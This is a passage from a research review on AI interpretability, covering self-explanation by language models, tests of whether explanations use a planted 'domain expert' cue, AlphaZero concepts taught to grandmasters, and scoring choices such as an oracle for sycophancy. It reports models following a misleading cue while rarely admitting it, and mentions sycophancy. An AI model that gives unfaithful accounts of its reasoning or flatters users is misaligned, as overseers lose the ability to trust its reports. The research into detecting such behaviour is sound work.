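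The table above supports the hypothesis, since Qwen3-8B predicted what happens to Qwen3-8B better than Llama-3.1-8B did. Li and colleagues trained more explainers for the feature-description task, which allows a more detailed comparison with Llama-3.1-8B as the target. A language model scored how closely each description matched the existing label, from 0 to 100. Whole activations have no labels, so their score is a simulation score multiplied by 100.

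| Explainer | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with activations matched first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse than the target, so general ability doesn't explain the ranking. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the same family, did as well as the target. A model with different weights can therefore have the same advantage if its activations are similar enough. Llama-3.1-70B improved greatly when Li and colleagues first trained a linear map to translate the target's activations into its own. They conclude that similarity between two models' activations predicts how well one can explain the other. "Privileged access" is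 too strong a term for this, because it suggests that only the model itself has the access.

Similar activations cannot fully explain the gap between Qwen and Llama in the hint task, where the gap is largest and the explainer receives only text. An easier way for a copy of Qwen to predict Qwen's answers may be to work out what it would answer itself with and without the hint. Someone who wants to know whether the hint mattered may not care how the explainer reached its prediction, but the prediction could be right without explaining how the hint had its effect.

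Self-explanation also needed less training data. When trained on 1,024 features per layer (0.8% of the full training set), Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score on feature labels, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

The labels are another weak point. A person reviewed 100 descriptions that had scored 0 and attributed only about 27 of the scores to the explainer's mistakes. In about 43 cases, the existing label was ambiguous or wrong. For example, one feature was active on phrases like "rather than", but its existing label mentioned technical terms related to computation. The explainer's description, "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts", was better. The scores therefore probably understate the explainer's accuracy on features, and a model trained on automatic labels does not always copy their errors. Patching results don't have this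 problem because they record what the target did.

### Whether a self-explanation uses the cause

An explainer trained in this way can give the right answer without using the computation that it describes. The opposite may also happen, since a model might use a cause while writing its explanation but never name it. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a standard of evidence for deciding whether a known cause enters the computation that writes the explanation. A researcher first manipulates something that is known to change the answer. She then intervenes on the model's representation of it and measures the effect on the explanation. Finally, she repeats the intervention with a control that resembles the first as closely as possible but carries no information about the cause:

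specific effect = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control

Eftekharizadeh added the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)" before each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions, where X was always wrong. The sentence raised the rate at which three open models chose X by 64 to 68 percentage points. Their explanations credited the expert in only 1.75%, 0.43% and 6.43% of cases.

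To study the explanations, Eftekharizadeh fixed the answer at X and added "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The comparison prompt was the same except that the expert named a different wrong option. Three kinds of evidence at first seemed to show that the explanation used the cue.

The first was that a few components appeared to carry most of the cue's effect on the explanation. On one set of questions, they carried 2.42 times as much as random components of the same kind. On another set, the ratio was 1.85, below the paper's minimum of 2.

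Nearly all of the effect of patching came from inserting activations from another run, whichever option they represented. When Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that explained it, the explanation's next-word probabilities changed by 0.194. Activations from a run in which the expert had named the other option changed them by 0.189.

Eftekharizadeh could tell very accurately from the model's activations which option the expert had named, and found directions that represented it. Eftekharizadeh then edited the activations along these directions and expressed each effect as a percentage of the change from actually swapping the expert's opinion. The main control was a direction fitted in the same way after scrambling the option labels.

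| Model | Largest clear effect | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | There was no effect to explain |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01% | Negligible, and the edits differed in size from the controls |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28% | The scrambled direction had 61% to 76% of the same effect |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.05% | Passed, but its edits were about 3 and 12 times larger than the controls |

For Llama-3.2-3B, the effect was clearly larger than that of a random direction with similar geometry, a control many researchers would have accepted as sufficient. Only the test with scrambled labels showed that the fitting procedure could produce most of the effect without information about which option the expert had named. Sutter and colleagues had shown a similar danger on a larger scale with their maps for random networks.

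Eftekharizadeh concludes that nobody has established that these explanations use the cue, but does not claim that they ignore it. This caution is needed because the last test could easily have missed such a use. Each edit changed one direction, in one layer, at one token, and the sentence about the expert was still in the prompt, so the model could read it directly while writing the explanation. Swapping the expert's opinion also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer, so even a larger effect could have come from the agreement rather than from the option named. The controls are more useful than the result for these four models, and other researchers could use them to test whether Li and colleagues' trained explainers draw on the causes they report.

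### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

The scores so far don't involve a reader, but an explanation can also succeed by making a person better at something. Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and taught them to grandmasters. Joshi and colleagues cite the result as remarkable evidence that concepts interpreted from a network can improve grandmasters' play. They also cite the study for the idea that a network may contain structure that people have no words for, so new words have to be invented.

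Testing whether an explanation improves a grandmaster's play is different from asking her to rate it. She may find the explanation elegant and still choose the wrong move, and a chess program stronger than any person can judge the move regardless of her opinion. The test also requires her to learn the concept, whereas an explainer's description can predict a neuron's activity without anybody having learned from it.

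To attribute an improvement to a concept, a researcher has to test players on positions they have not studied and rule out the effect of practice. Players could also improve by copying the kinds of moves the program makes without understanding the concept behind them.

Even if learning a concept really improves people's chess, that doesn't show that the explanation is faithful. The concept might be sound advice even though AlphaZero chooses its moves in some other way, much as carrying the 1 is a sound way to add but doesn't seem to be how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it. To show that AlphaZero relies on the concept, a researcher would have to alter the concept's representation inside the program and check whether the moves change as predicted. Showing that people understand the program's own reasoning therefore requires both teaching them the concept and intervening on the program.

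### Choosing questions and differences

These scores still depend on human judgement, but most of it now comes earlier, when people choose which experiments to run. The scores don't test whether an explainer is right about anything those experiments left out. Li and colleagues' explainer learned about hints because the researchers inserted hints, and its training would not reward it for reporting a cause that nobody had thought to vary.

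People also have to decide what an explanation predicts. More than 30% of the descriptions by Bills and colleagues contain the words "related to". One reads "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could cover the ingredients of pizza, all Italian food, or both. Huang and colleagues had to choose a reading before they could count errors. They suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language. Such explanations would make exact predictions, but fewer people could read them.

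The same oracle can look useless or useful depending on how its answers are scored. Bauer and colleagues tested whether an oracle could detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. Its answers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, because it nearly always said "No". But it gave "Yes" a relatively higher score when the model was sycophantic, and it ranked a sycophantic case above an ordinary one 83% of the time. The oracle would therefore be useless to a developer who needs a yes-or-no answer, but it could help them decide which conversations to read first.

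Finally, researchers have to decide which changes in the model's behaviour an explanation should predict. Li and colleagues count the output as changed when the most likely next word changes. This works for questions about capital cities, where "France" and "Italy" are different answers. But when a model refuses a request, a patch might change the first word from "Sorry" to "Unfortunately" while the model still refuses. Another patch might keep the first word but make the model comply two sentences later. An explainer trained to predict changes in the next word would learn to report the first change and miss the second.
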